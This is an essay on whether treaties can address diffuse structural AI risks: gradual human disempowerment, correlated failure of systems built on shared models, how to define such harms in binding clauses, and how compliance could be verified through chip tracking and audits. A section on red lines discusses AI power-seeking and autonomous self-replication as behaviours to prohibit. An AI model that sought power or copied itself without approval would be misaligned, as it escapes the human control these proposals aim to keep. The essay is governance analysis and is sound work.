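# Whether International Agreements Can Address Diffuse Structural AI Risks

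## What diffuse structural AI risks are and why their place in treaties is disputed

A diffuse structural AI risk arises from many individually tolerable uses of AI and the incentives behind them. No single actor is responsible, and the harm often has no definite starting point. Examples include the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, and the simultaneous failure of many systems that run on the same model. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether states should address these risks through international agreements. Sceptics consider the risks too vague, too contested or too much a matter of domestic policy to negotiate over, and want treaties to cover only dangers that inspectors can check for, such as AI help in making a biological weapon. Others answer that a treaty that omits the slow risks will seem to permit them, and that states are wasting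 the years in which they could still coordinate.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, writers on AI policy mostly sorted its dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that these categories focus attention on the last link of a causal chain, the faulty system or the bad actor, when much of the danger comes from the situation in which people build and use the technology. They cited the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside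 its competitors, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

A risk has a structural cause if it would have stayed about the same had a single agent, such as a terrorist or a careless programmer, behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Competition can affect how AI is built, as when it pushed Uber's engineers into a bad trade-off, but AI can also change the competition. If better data processing lets one nuclear power track another's missile submarines, a government that fears for its submarines has reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

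The category is broad, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that its boundaries are vague if structural risks are defined as those in which structural causes are especially important. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but was also an accident. The word "diffuse" narrows the category somewhat. A nuclear crisis made worse by AI would be structural but not diffuse, because it would happen at an identifiable time between a few governments, and arms-control negotiators know that kind of event well. Diplomacy is harder when the causes are thousands of unremarkable decisions.

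Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead classifies existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, by the path that leads to catastrophe. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically because an AI system far more capable than people escapes their control. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and the displacement of workers build up and weaken the systems that a society relies on, until a modest shock causes a collapse. Researchers usually classify these disruptions as ethical or social risks, separate from existential risk, because each is limited and recoverable. Kasirzadeh argues that this separation hides how the smaller harms might lead to an existential catastrophe.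 Her account depends on critical thresholds, for which a treaty drafter would want numbers. She lists ways of setting them (risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and continuous monitoring) but leaves their values to other work.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe gradual disempowerment, a slow process that needs no shock to trigger it. Their argument, first released in January 2025, starts with why economies and states now serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The less noticed reason is that these institutions cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a firm needs staff, so both have to keep people healthy, educated and more or less willing.

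Next, AI becomes cheaper or better at this work and the judgement it requires. Firms replace clerks with AI and ministries replace analysts, each for sound reasons, and organisations that don't do the same fall behind. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

As institutions need people less, they have less reason to be accountable to them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' labour, has little incentive to keep representing those citizens. Something similar already happens in rentier states, where income from oil or minerals means rulers have less need to bargain with taxpayers. People's votes and purchases also lose influence, because humans make fewer of the important decisions.

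Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not protect workers, and public opinion may not correct the state, because changes in the economy, politics and culture can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the profit on influencing law and opinion. Cultural change alters what voters ask for, and the resulting policy helps the same companies grow. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become effectively irreversible and end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They think alignment, the technical work of making an AI system do what its designers intend, is not enough, because each system could do exactly that while humanity still loses power.

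*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more automation does not by itself amount to existential disempowerment, which requires an extensive and permanent loss of influence, and that someone has to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The paper represents human agency as a quantity between 0 and 1 but calls this conceptual shorthand, and it is far from a figure that one government could report to another.

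The most common objection is that the whole predicted future is speculative. A reader who commented on *Gradual disempowerment*, the forum post that presented the paper, asked for more concrete scenarios and firmer empirical claims. There is some evidence of a smaller problem among individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for "situational disempowerment", in which relying on a model distorts a person's perception of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not authentically their own. The paper suggests a link to the larger scenario, since teams of humans and AI might outcompete people working alone while serving human values less well. But it describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what its own definition covers.

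Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds to the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit's group. He finds that the feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse, and that societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Yet the history of technology is full of movements, counter-movements and reversals. He expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

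*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a reader who takes AI risk seriously, makes a different objection. It argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own the capital, and if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to human owners. Those owners will also decide what culture sells. If alignment succeeds, the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies will have honest AI advisers and every reason to keep control. On this view, the remaining danger is that very few people will hold power. The notes give a guess that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That guess was made after a couple of days with the paper and deserves little weight.

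Kulveit's group had anticipated part of this. One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. They reply that it did so while economies still needed human participation, so the record is weak evidence about a time when they do not. Another objection is that people would notice and resist. They reply that resistance in one domain has to hold against pressure from the others. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by a member of the group, adds that specialists tend to assume the solution will come from a part of society they know less well. For example, an economist may count on the state, and a political scientist on the economy.

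This is a good reply to anyone who says that somebody will surely step in, but it does not give a probability or a date. Jedlička's later complaint that the scenarios lack counter-movements also still partly holds, because the paper discusses resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. The two critiques weaken the case for international agreements less than they seem to. An agreement between states is itself one of the missing counter-movements, and if organised resistance can redirect the process, states have something to organise. The concentration of power that worries the other critic can also result from ordinary market competition without any plot, in which case the drift is the same but fewer people lose.

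### Correlated failure and the vocabulary of agreements

Correlated failure means that many systems fail at once, in the same way, because they share a model, a supplier or training data. Suppose that ten banks each run a fraud filter that goes wrong one day in a hundred and blocks honest payments. If the filters are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in a hundred billion billion, and customers can nearly always pay from another account. If all ten banks license the same model and its errors make every filter fail together, the chance is one in a hundred, or three to four days a year. A supervisor who examines each bank separately would miss this risk, because each filter fails as often as before. Researchers have begun to measure how failures correlate between models.

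Unlike gradual disempowerment, correlated failure happens at a specific time and often has a traceable source, a difference that matters to negotiators. Its causes build up unnoticed through purchases that are each reasonable. In its timing and traceability, however, it is close to an acute risk, meaning the risk of a distinct, datable event with an identifiable source. The usual example of an acute risk is AI help in making a biological weapon. Proposals against acute risks often take the form of a red line, a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is meant to hold in all circumstances.

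International agreements can take several forms besides treaties that prohibit conduct. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A framework convention is a treaty that first sets aims, institutions and reporting duties, and leaves specific limits to later protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention did this for the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. Declarations and resolutions are not legally binding. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, an article by human rights advocates, cites a March 2024 resolution in which the UN General Assembly called on states to refrain from AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. States can also adopt shared technical standards. The form matters because a government that would never accept a binding limit on automation in its own ministries might still agree to report on it.

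A risk is tractable for an international agreement if states can define it, observe it, agree on it and reduce it through commitments they could plausibly make. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a similar list for international norms: a sufficiently common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish those who cross them. Monitoring is needed for verification, in which other parties check that a state or company does what it promised. States also need a cross-border stake, meaning an interest in how other states handle the risk, or they have no reason to bargain. Finally, the agreement must have a realistic prospect of reducing the risk. For example, states could define "human oversight" precisely, put an official in front of every AI decision and verify that he is there, but still find that he approves whatever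 the system recommends.

### Who holds which part of the two positions

Few authors argue the treaty question directly. Most of what follows is reconstructed from writing on red lines, verification, treaty design and the risks themselves, and several of the writers might not accept this use of their arguments.

Of the sceptics' objections, vagueness is the easiest to document. One commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* thought that most people pass over these threat models because they seem "very up in the air", while others look more obviously real and ready to work on. Another objection is that the forecasts are contested. Jedlička disputes the scenarios, though he does not argue for narrow treaties. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement on specific prohibitions, supports the form of treaty sceptics prefer, but people can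 ask for red lines without wanting to leave everything else out. The objection that these are domestic matters is largely reconstructed from ordinary diplomatic practice. Governments seldom negotiate over who staffs each other's ministries, though competitive pressure between states may give them a reason to.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most developed sceptical argument, which concerns timing. It argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, while work on gradual problems can wait. Those problems become visible as they grow, so people will understand them better later and will have better AI to help. The argument is about research priorities, but it can easily be extended to treaties, with scarce diplomatic effort going to the dangers that give no second chance. However, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also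 suggests that coordination will be fairly easy, because few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. If that is right, an agreement is more feasible than most sceptics allow.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe come closest to arguing directly that treaties should cover structural risks. They argue that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky action, coordinated changes in behaviour are often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. They wanted the work to start during what they then called a time of relative calm, so that governments would not have to settle in the middle of a crisis how to deliberate. Kasirzadeh calls for a fundamental rethinking of how to govern existential risk from AI, and Kulveit and colleagues call for governance that addresses the incremental erosion of human influence, but neither call includes a treaty proposal.

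The article by human rights advocates comes closest to the claim that silence signals acceptance. They write that daily acceptance of harmful AI uses has produced a "permissive operating environment", and they criticise recent instruments, including the Council of Europe's convention on AI, for lacking effective enforcement or exempting the worst uses. But they are describing how people get used to deployed systems, and applying this to a treaty's silence requires a further inference. They also want states to apply existing human rights law, and do not ask for a new treaty on diffuse risks.

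Both sides can agree that gradual disempowerment would be slow, but they disagree about whether that makes it safe to delay an agreement. If people keep their votes, money and bargaining power while the evidence comes in, waiting does little harm and the eventual agreement will be better informed. In the account of Kulveit and colleagues, people lose these very things along the way, and a government might see the problem clearly only once it has less reason to act on it.

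## Defining a diffuse risk precisely enough to bind states

Governments that wanted to act on gradual disempowerment before it became obvious would first have to agree on how to define it. Some sceptics doubt that anyone can state where the harm begins, and others point out that people do not agree that it is a harm. Better drafting can solve only the first of these problems.

### What treaty wording has to do

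A treaty's wording must be clear enough for a government to know what it has to do and for other governments to recognise a breach. It must also leave little room for self-serving readings. Clear wording matters more in a treaty than in domestic law because a country's courts can settle what a law means, while states usually go before an international tribunal only if they consent.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 meets these demands in a few pages. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states carry out such tests, any state can refrain from them, and a nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide.

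Most treaties are less precise. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of why states keep or break their agreements, discusses the 1972 ABM treaty, which limited missile defences. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country and face outwards. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. After years of argument, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

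Washington stretched a different term, "components". The treaty prohibited tests of certain missile-defence components, and a legal unit in the Defense Department wrote secret rules under which the planned US tests involved none. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests that depended on design limits outsiders could not see.

American officials could show a serious breach even though "periphery" was vague, partly because a radar is a large object that satellites can photograph. It is harder to detect that an office's staff have stopped questioning their software, because the office looks much the same from outside.

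### Power-seeking and self-replication

Advocates of red lines have had to think hard about definitions, because a prohibition that nobody can test is of little use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog that does not represent the OECD's views, contrasts two possible prohibitions. One would forbid "power-seeking", in which an AI system unduly increases its power and influence. It is unclear whether this would cover a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power to finish a user's harmless task. The other would forbid autonomous self-replication, in which a system copies or improves itself without human approval. This is easier to define because a tester can look for an identifiable event, such as a copy of the model running on an unauthorised server.

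For difficult terms, the post recommends starting with two boundaries that separate definitely acceptable behaviour from definitely unacceptable behaviour, with a grey area between them. Policymakers, regulators and experts then work through particular cases to narrow the grey area until the remaining doubt is negligible. Developers must then prove that their systems will stay on the acceptable side. The post tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", and adds that a list of special cases could clarify the term instead.

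The trial definition is an improvement because it replaces a motive with a result. But the word "substantially" again leaves the threshold unclear, and a system that installs a better search tool at its user's request might meet the definition. The prohibition on self-replication is also less clear-cut than the contrast suggests. Copying is a single event, but the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes systems capable of "significantly improving themselves" in its example of this prohibition, and improvement comes in degrees. The call's organisers leave exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

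Some acute risks are just as hard to define. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a Forum council, says a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable and universal, but concedes that some of its examples fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction, for example, is difficult to define because its effectiveness depends on what the user intends and already knows. A paragraph on growing bacteria may help one reader with coursework but give another the missing step in making a weapon. Sceptics who accept a treaty on that danger can't reject one on diffuse risks merely because its terms are vague. They would have to show that the vagueness of diffuse risks can't be resolved case by case.

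Regulators could apply the OECD.AI method to a tax office. Using AI to translate letters would clearly be acceptable, while letting AI set every assessment, with no official able to inspect or change the result, clearly would not. With enough cases, regulators could classify most of the uses in between. But gradual disempowerment can occur even if thousands of offices and firms each stay on the acceptable side, so a well-drawn line might not reduce the total harm. Negotiators on air pollution could limit a country's total emissions. For AI, they would need a comparable measure of total human influence, or rules for individual offices strict enough to keep the combined effect small.

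### Definitions of disempowerment

Researchers have not yet supplied such a total. Even for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment needs more exploratory research to develop a formal framework that defines it clearly. The paper repeats two questions that Kulveit and colleagues left open and that a treaty drafter would need answered: how to distinguish AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, and at what thresholds that influence becomes critically compromised.

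Some definitions exist. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines gradual disempowerment as a permanent loss of human agency through institutional mechanisms that require no malice, sudden jump in capability or open suppression. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines people as permanently disempowered once they have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way to regain it. They may keep their formal authority throughout.

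Permanence is a sensible condition for calling something a catastrophe, but a treaty that made it a condition of breach would be unenforceable, because by the time an inspector could certify the breach, nobody could correct it. Drafters would have to use an earlier sign, such as a ministry no longer being able to do its work with the AI system switched off.

For a single person who takes advice from an AI system, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula:

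$$Dis_t = V_{u_0}^{alone}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t^{beh}]$$

The first term is the value the person could have attained without the AI, judged by her initial goals, $u_0$. The second is the value she can be expected to attain, judged by the same goals, if she keeps behaving as she does at time $t$. If she could have reached 10 without the AI and can now be expected to reach 7, her disempowerment is 3. The definition uses her initial goals because an adviser that changed her goals might otherwise seem to have served her well. Part of the loss can arise even if her goals stay the same, because she can achieve less than before when she ignores the advice.

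Negotiators could not easily apply this formula to a country, because they would have to decide whose goals to use and estimate what the country would have attained without AI, which nobody can observe. The formula also counts the benefits of a benevolent adviser, so good results can offset a loss of control. By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows that people could be numerous and prosperous but permanently disempowered. More precise wording will not settle whether prosperity can make up for lost influence, because that is a question about values.

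### Unclear thresholds and disputed harms

A term is vague if people agree that something is bad but not where it begins, and contested if they disagree about whether it is bad at all. AI help with a biological weapon is vague, but governments do not defend giving such help to terrorists. Correlated failure is also vague, since supervisors may not know how many banks can safely share one model, but no finance ministry wants all its banks to block payments at once.

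Experts ran into both problems at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law held in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed session in which 76 people from 16 countries, including staff of AI companies and national AI safety institutes, discussed possible red lines. It lists ideas that gathered notable support, not a consensus, and does not attribute them to individuals.

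Participants found it hard to define which effects of manipulation are "material" and to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. People respond differently to the same system, and the effects often appear late. One suggestion was to compare people working alone, people assisted by AI, and AI working alone, to see whether a system increases the ability to manipulate beyond an acceptable threshold. Somebody would still have to choose that threshold. Participants had the same difficulty choosing a threshold for AI systems that improve other AI systems. That process is continuous and has already begun, so any limit will look arbitrary to those it constrains.

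Several participants also warned that industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before governments act could mean systemic harms are never addressed. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it comes from a meeting that grew out of a campaign for red lines. But it applies well to diffuse risks, because a regulator that must trace a harm to one system could never act on a harm made up of thousands of small contributions.

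Dropping the demand for evidence altogether would let a government accuse a rival without showing anything. A compromise could work like speed limits. Legislators need evidence that fast driving is dangerous in general, but the police only have to prove how fast a driver was going, not that he would have crashed. A treaty could likewise rely on general evidence when states draft it and on evidence of conduct when they enforce it. For gradual disempowerment, however, the general evidence is still thin.

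Gradual disempowerment is also contested. A government that automates its benefits office may pay claims faster, make fewer mistakes and give clerks fewer chances to take bribes. If citizens like the result, the government will deny that they have lost anything. The Athens participants noted that a country may suffer serious economic and social harm if it is slow to use AI in critical infrastructure, so some governments could be reluctant to strictly limit their own systems.

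Governments also disagree about how much influence citizens should have over officials, and one that has never depended on votes may not consider it harmful for votes to carry less weight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* leaves open how influence is distributed among people, so a country could keep plenty of human influence in total while a small elite held nearly all of it. States would disagree about whether to call that disempowerment or order. Narrower prohibitions, such as bans on discrimination, have similar problems. The World Economic Forum article acknowledges that countries vary widely in which groups they protect.

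Working through cases can narrow a grey area, but it will not persuade a government that wants the disputed outcome. Negotiators can still look for a part of the problem on which governments agree, or settle for a non-binding commitment. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation that calls for prohibiting the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Governments with very different political ideas can therefore endorse a statement of values, at least when it is not legally binding. They can also agree on a procedure without agreeing on what counts as harm.

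### Three sample clauses

How serious these problems are depends on what a clause regulates. The clauses below are illustrations, not text from any negotiation. The first regulates an outcome.

> Each Party shall ensure that the use of AI does not substantially reduce the influence of its people over public decisions.

This describes what people fear, but a minister could not use it to decide whether to automate a permit office. To allege a breach, another government would need a measure of influence, a starting level, and proof that AI rather than low turnout or a new constitution had caused the decline. The accused government could point to its elections, which might continue as before while officials did whatever the software recommended. Outcome clauses can work if the parties agree on what to count. Chayes and Chayes mention duties to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent from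 a baseline, which can be counted in tonnes in every country.

A second clause could regulate conduct.

> No Party shall allow an AI decision that refuses asylum, withdraws a welfare benefit or imposes a criminal sentence to take effect until an official with authority to change it has examined the case.

Participants in Athens proposed preserving human judgement in the courts and giving people a right to challenge AI decisions that materially affect their lives. Under a clause like this, a government clearly must change the law and employ enough officials to examine cases. Other states can check compliance by reading the law and hearing from people whose cases nobody examined.

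The definition depends heavily on what "examined" means. An official who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. The Athens participants, discussing military systems, expected that it would always be difficult to verify whether a person was merely "rubber-stamping" a model's decision. A drafter could limit the number of cases per day, but an official with more time for each case might still not think about it. Counting how often officials overrule the system would not help much, since a low figure could reflect good software or inattentive staff. *Who's in Charge?* makes the related point that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a problem for individual users.

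Governments could also evade the clause by relabelling. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. A ministry could similarly call every AI decision a recommendation. Lawyers also often infer from a list that whatever it omits is allowed, so a treaty that protects asylum, welfare and sentencing might seem to permit automation everywhere else. The treaty would also not cover private firms, where much of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe begins.

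A third clause could regulate procedure.

> Before a public authority transfers a class of decisions to an AI system, the Party shall publish an assessment of which decisions officials will stop making, how a person can challenge a result, and how the authority could resume the work without the system. The Party shall update the assessment every two years.

A civil servant could start work on this duty immediately, and other governments would notice if the document were missing. Governments would not have to agree that automation is harmful, because the duty is the same whether a transfer turns out well or badly. A government could still publish empty phrases, or divide a transfer into steps too small to count as "a class of decisions". Companies might also refuse to explain their systems, citing trade secrecy, which the Athens participants identified as a barrier to challenging AI decisions.

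Some states would fail to report without meaning to evade anything. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their annual consumption of the chemicals it covered. Most of the rest were developing countries, which generally could not do so without technical help.

The greater weakness is that a government could comply perfectly and still hand over every decision to AI systems. Chayes and Chayes describe how members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A published assessment gives citizens and other governments information they would otherwise lack, but it protects human influence only if somebody uses it to object and still has the power to be heard.

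### Treaties with open terms

Defenders of a broader agreement can reply that states have often signed treaties without defining their central terms. In 1992, governments adopted a climate convention that aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" but does not define "dangerous". The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, said that defining the term inherently involves normative judgements and that science can only partly support the task. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a history of the provision and its interpretations, found that specific examples of dangerous change implied limits anywhere from 1 to 4°C of warming. Economists also disagreed about how fast to act, partly because they gave different weight to future generations.

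Chayes and Chayes explain why drafters may deliberately choose general wording. Governments may not agree on anything more exact, or may find it wiser to set a direction than to foresee every case. The North Atlantic Treaty has lasted with a very general promise to maintain the capacity to resist armed attack. Detail creates loopholes. The START agreement on nuclear arsenals was the size of a telephone book, and that much detail can make a treaty so complicated that only a few specialists understand it.

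They also argue that a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance rather than a perfect one, much as American police tolerate drivers who go a little over the speed limit. Officials who oppose a treaty usually dispute what a rule means, because it is hard to persuade a bureaucracy to break the rule openly. An open clause on human influence could therefore have some effect even if no other state enforced it, since an official who opposed automating the immigration service, for example, could at least cite it.

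This reply assumes that states generally keep their agreements. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can verify this assumption, and adopt it because it helps in studying how to improve compliance. They also concede that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of honouring them, but credit the treaties with helping to inspire the revolutions of the 1980s against authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Human rights treaties are a close comparison for gradual disempowerment because both concern how a government treats its own people. Citizens who still have some power can use a public promise long after their rulers made it in bad faith.

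The climate convention's open term did not establish how much warming was too much, how far any country had to cut its emissions, or when a country was in breach. An international advisory group had already identified 2°C as an upper limit in the late 1980s, before the convention existed. Yet ten years after the convention came into force, the British think tank IPPR complained in *Setting a Long Term Climate Objective* that the objective was still undefined. European Union leaders endorsed the 2°C limit in 2005. Governments did not write a temperature goal into a treaty until the Paris Agreement of 2015, which still let each country determine its own contribution.

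Courts can make a treaty's vague duties more precise after states adopt it. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, argues that the court's interpretation of the Paris Agreement made the agreement's core duties to reduce emissions more precise. But this interpretation came more than thirty years after the climate convention, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose their influence during such a wait. Once climate negotiators were ready to choose a number, they could express it in degrees. States that promised to prevent a "dangerous loss of human influence" would also have to agree on what the number measured.

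## Measuring diffuse risks and verifying compliance

Measuring a harm and checking whether states keep their promises are different tasks, and a government may be able to do one but not the other. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air above a mountain in Hawaii without learning which country emitted it. An inspector can confirm that a ministry published its yearly report on AI without learning whether officials still make the decisions. A treaty on a diffuse risk needs both measurement, so that states can tell whether the problem is growing or the treaty is helping, and verification, because otherwise each state may suspect that the others have stopped complying. European states measured air pollution through a joint monitoring programme, and negotiators of an AI treaty would need something comparable.

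Researchers have worked out in some detail how to verify compliance, but mainly for the large data centers that train and run the most powerful models. The evidence on diffuse harms comes from exam-style tests of language models, surveys of financial supervisors and records of people's conversations with chatbots.

### What inspectors could learn from chips

Companies train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. These chips pass through a narrow supply chain, so inspectors have something physical to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three tasks: locating the chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a government testing another's model has the right one.

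Inspectors could locate chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. They could start at once if governments let them in. A less intrusive method is for each chip to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply means the chip is near the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

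The second task resembles an audit of working hours. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check samples by rerunning part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose a treaty banned runs of more than 10 million chip-hours. A data centre with 5,000 chips has about 44 million chip-hours a year, and if inspectors can account for 40 million of them, the remaining 4 million are too few for a violation. But three such data centres working together would have 12 million unexplained hours, enough for a banned run, so spreading a run over several sites makes the audit harder. One remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves, while their connection to the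 outside would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow to take part in a training run elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a state declares and looking for what it does not declare. For declared work, inspectors confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, inspectors account for the use of known data centres and search for hidden ones.

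Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification. The first uses security features inside the chips to log what each chip ran. Two more use equipment attached from outside, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to record quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

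Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a government would have to defeat every layer at the same time to cheat safely. If it tampered with the chips' logs to hide a training run, it might still be caught because the power meters showed more electricity than the declared work needed. If it also falsified the meters, an engineer might report the run.

Little of this equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their working paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed. Scher and Thiergart also think that most of the methods need years of development, but add that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. Whistleblower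 programmes and interviews could begin soonest, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to their government.

### Chip records and dependence on AI

Baker and colleagues deliberately restrict their methods to thousands of chips used for several months, which leaves smaller activities private. A ministry can hand its decisions to AI using far fewer chips. If a benefits office sent a model 10,000 claims a day, and the model read and wrote a total of 5,000 words per claim, it would process about 580 words a second on average. A single server with several AI chips could handle that. If the office rented the service from a company abroad, inspectors might find no relevant chips in the country.

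Even a complete log would cover only the computer's part in a decision. It might show that the model recommended refusing a claim, but not whether an official then read the file or had the authority to disagree. An office where clerks use the model to draft letters and rewrite most of them could produce the same daily traffic as an office that has dismissed its clerks. For a whole economy, the number of chips in use shows roughly how much computing is done, but not whether managers could still run their firms without it.

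Baker and colleagues acknowledge a related gap for acute risks. Inspectors may confirm that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, but someone still has to show that the limit reduces the danger. For biological weapons, researchers can at least test whether a model gives useful help. For gradual disempowerment, it is hard to say what they would test for, since it can happen without any model misbehaving.

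Extending hardware monitoring to small users would also be unwise. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and centralise power. A system that let a few governments watch every office's use of AI could weaken people's influence over their institutions, which it was meant to protect.

States can check some promises about diffuse risks, such as promises to publish assessments or to have officials examine asylum refusals, without monitoring chips. Of the methods for monitoring data centres, interviews and whistleblower protection would be much more useful than power meters for verifying such promises in a benefits office.

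### Ten banks and one model

For correlated failure, a simple calculation shows what supervisors need to know. Suppose that ten banks each use a model to manage their lending, and that in a given market shock each model fails with probability 5 per cent. If the failures are independent, the probability that five or more banks fail together is

$$P(X \geq 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.00006$$

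or about 0.006 per cent, roughly one shock in 16,000. If all ten banks use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the probability is 5 per cent, or one shock in 20.

As with the fraud filters described earlier, testing each bank alone gives the same result in both cases. Adding the results doesn't help, because the average number of failing banks is also the same, at half a bank per shock. The supervisor needs data on which banks share a supplier.

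The danger can be high even when only some of the banks share a model. If five use the same one and the other five each use their own, the probability that at least five fail is still 5 per cent, because a failure of the shared model brings down five banks. If only four share a model, the probability drops to about 1.3 per cent, because at least one of the other six banks also has to fail in the same shock. A fifth bank that switches to the popular model therefore makes a joint failure of this size nearly four times as likely, though its own risk doesn't change.

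A supervisor with a register of suppliers could make this calculation for a real banking system. But it assumes that models from different suppliers fail independently, and tests of language models give reason to doubt that.

### Different models with similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They left out correct answers because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a public ranking run at Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On average, pairs of models agreed 60 per cent of the time. A second dataset, from the AI platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models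 and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Pairs in that dataset agreed 42.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.7 per cent expected from random choice.

Models from the same company or built on the same basic design agreed more often on their mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A supervisor who relied on suppliers' names would have counted them as independent.

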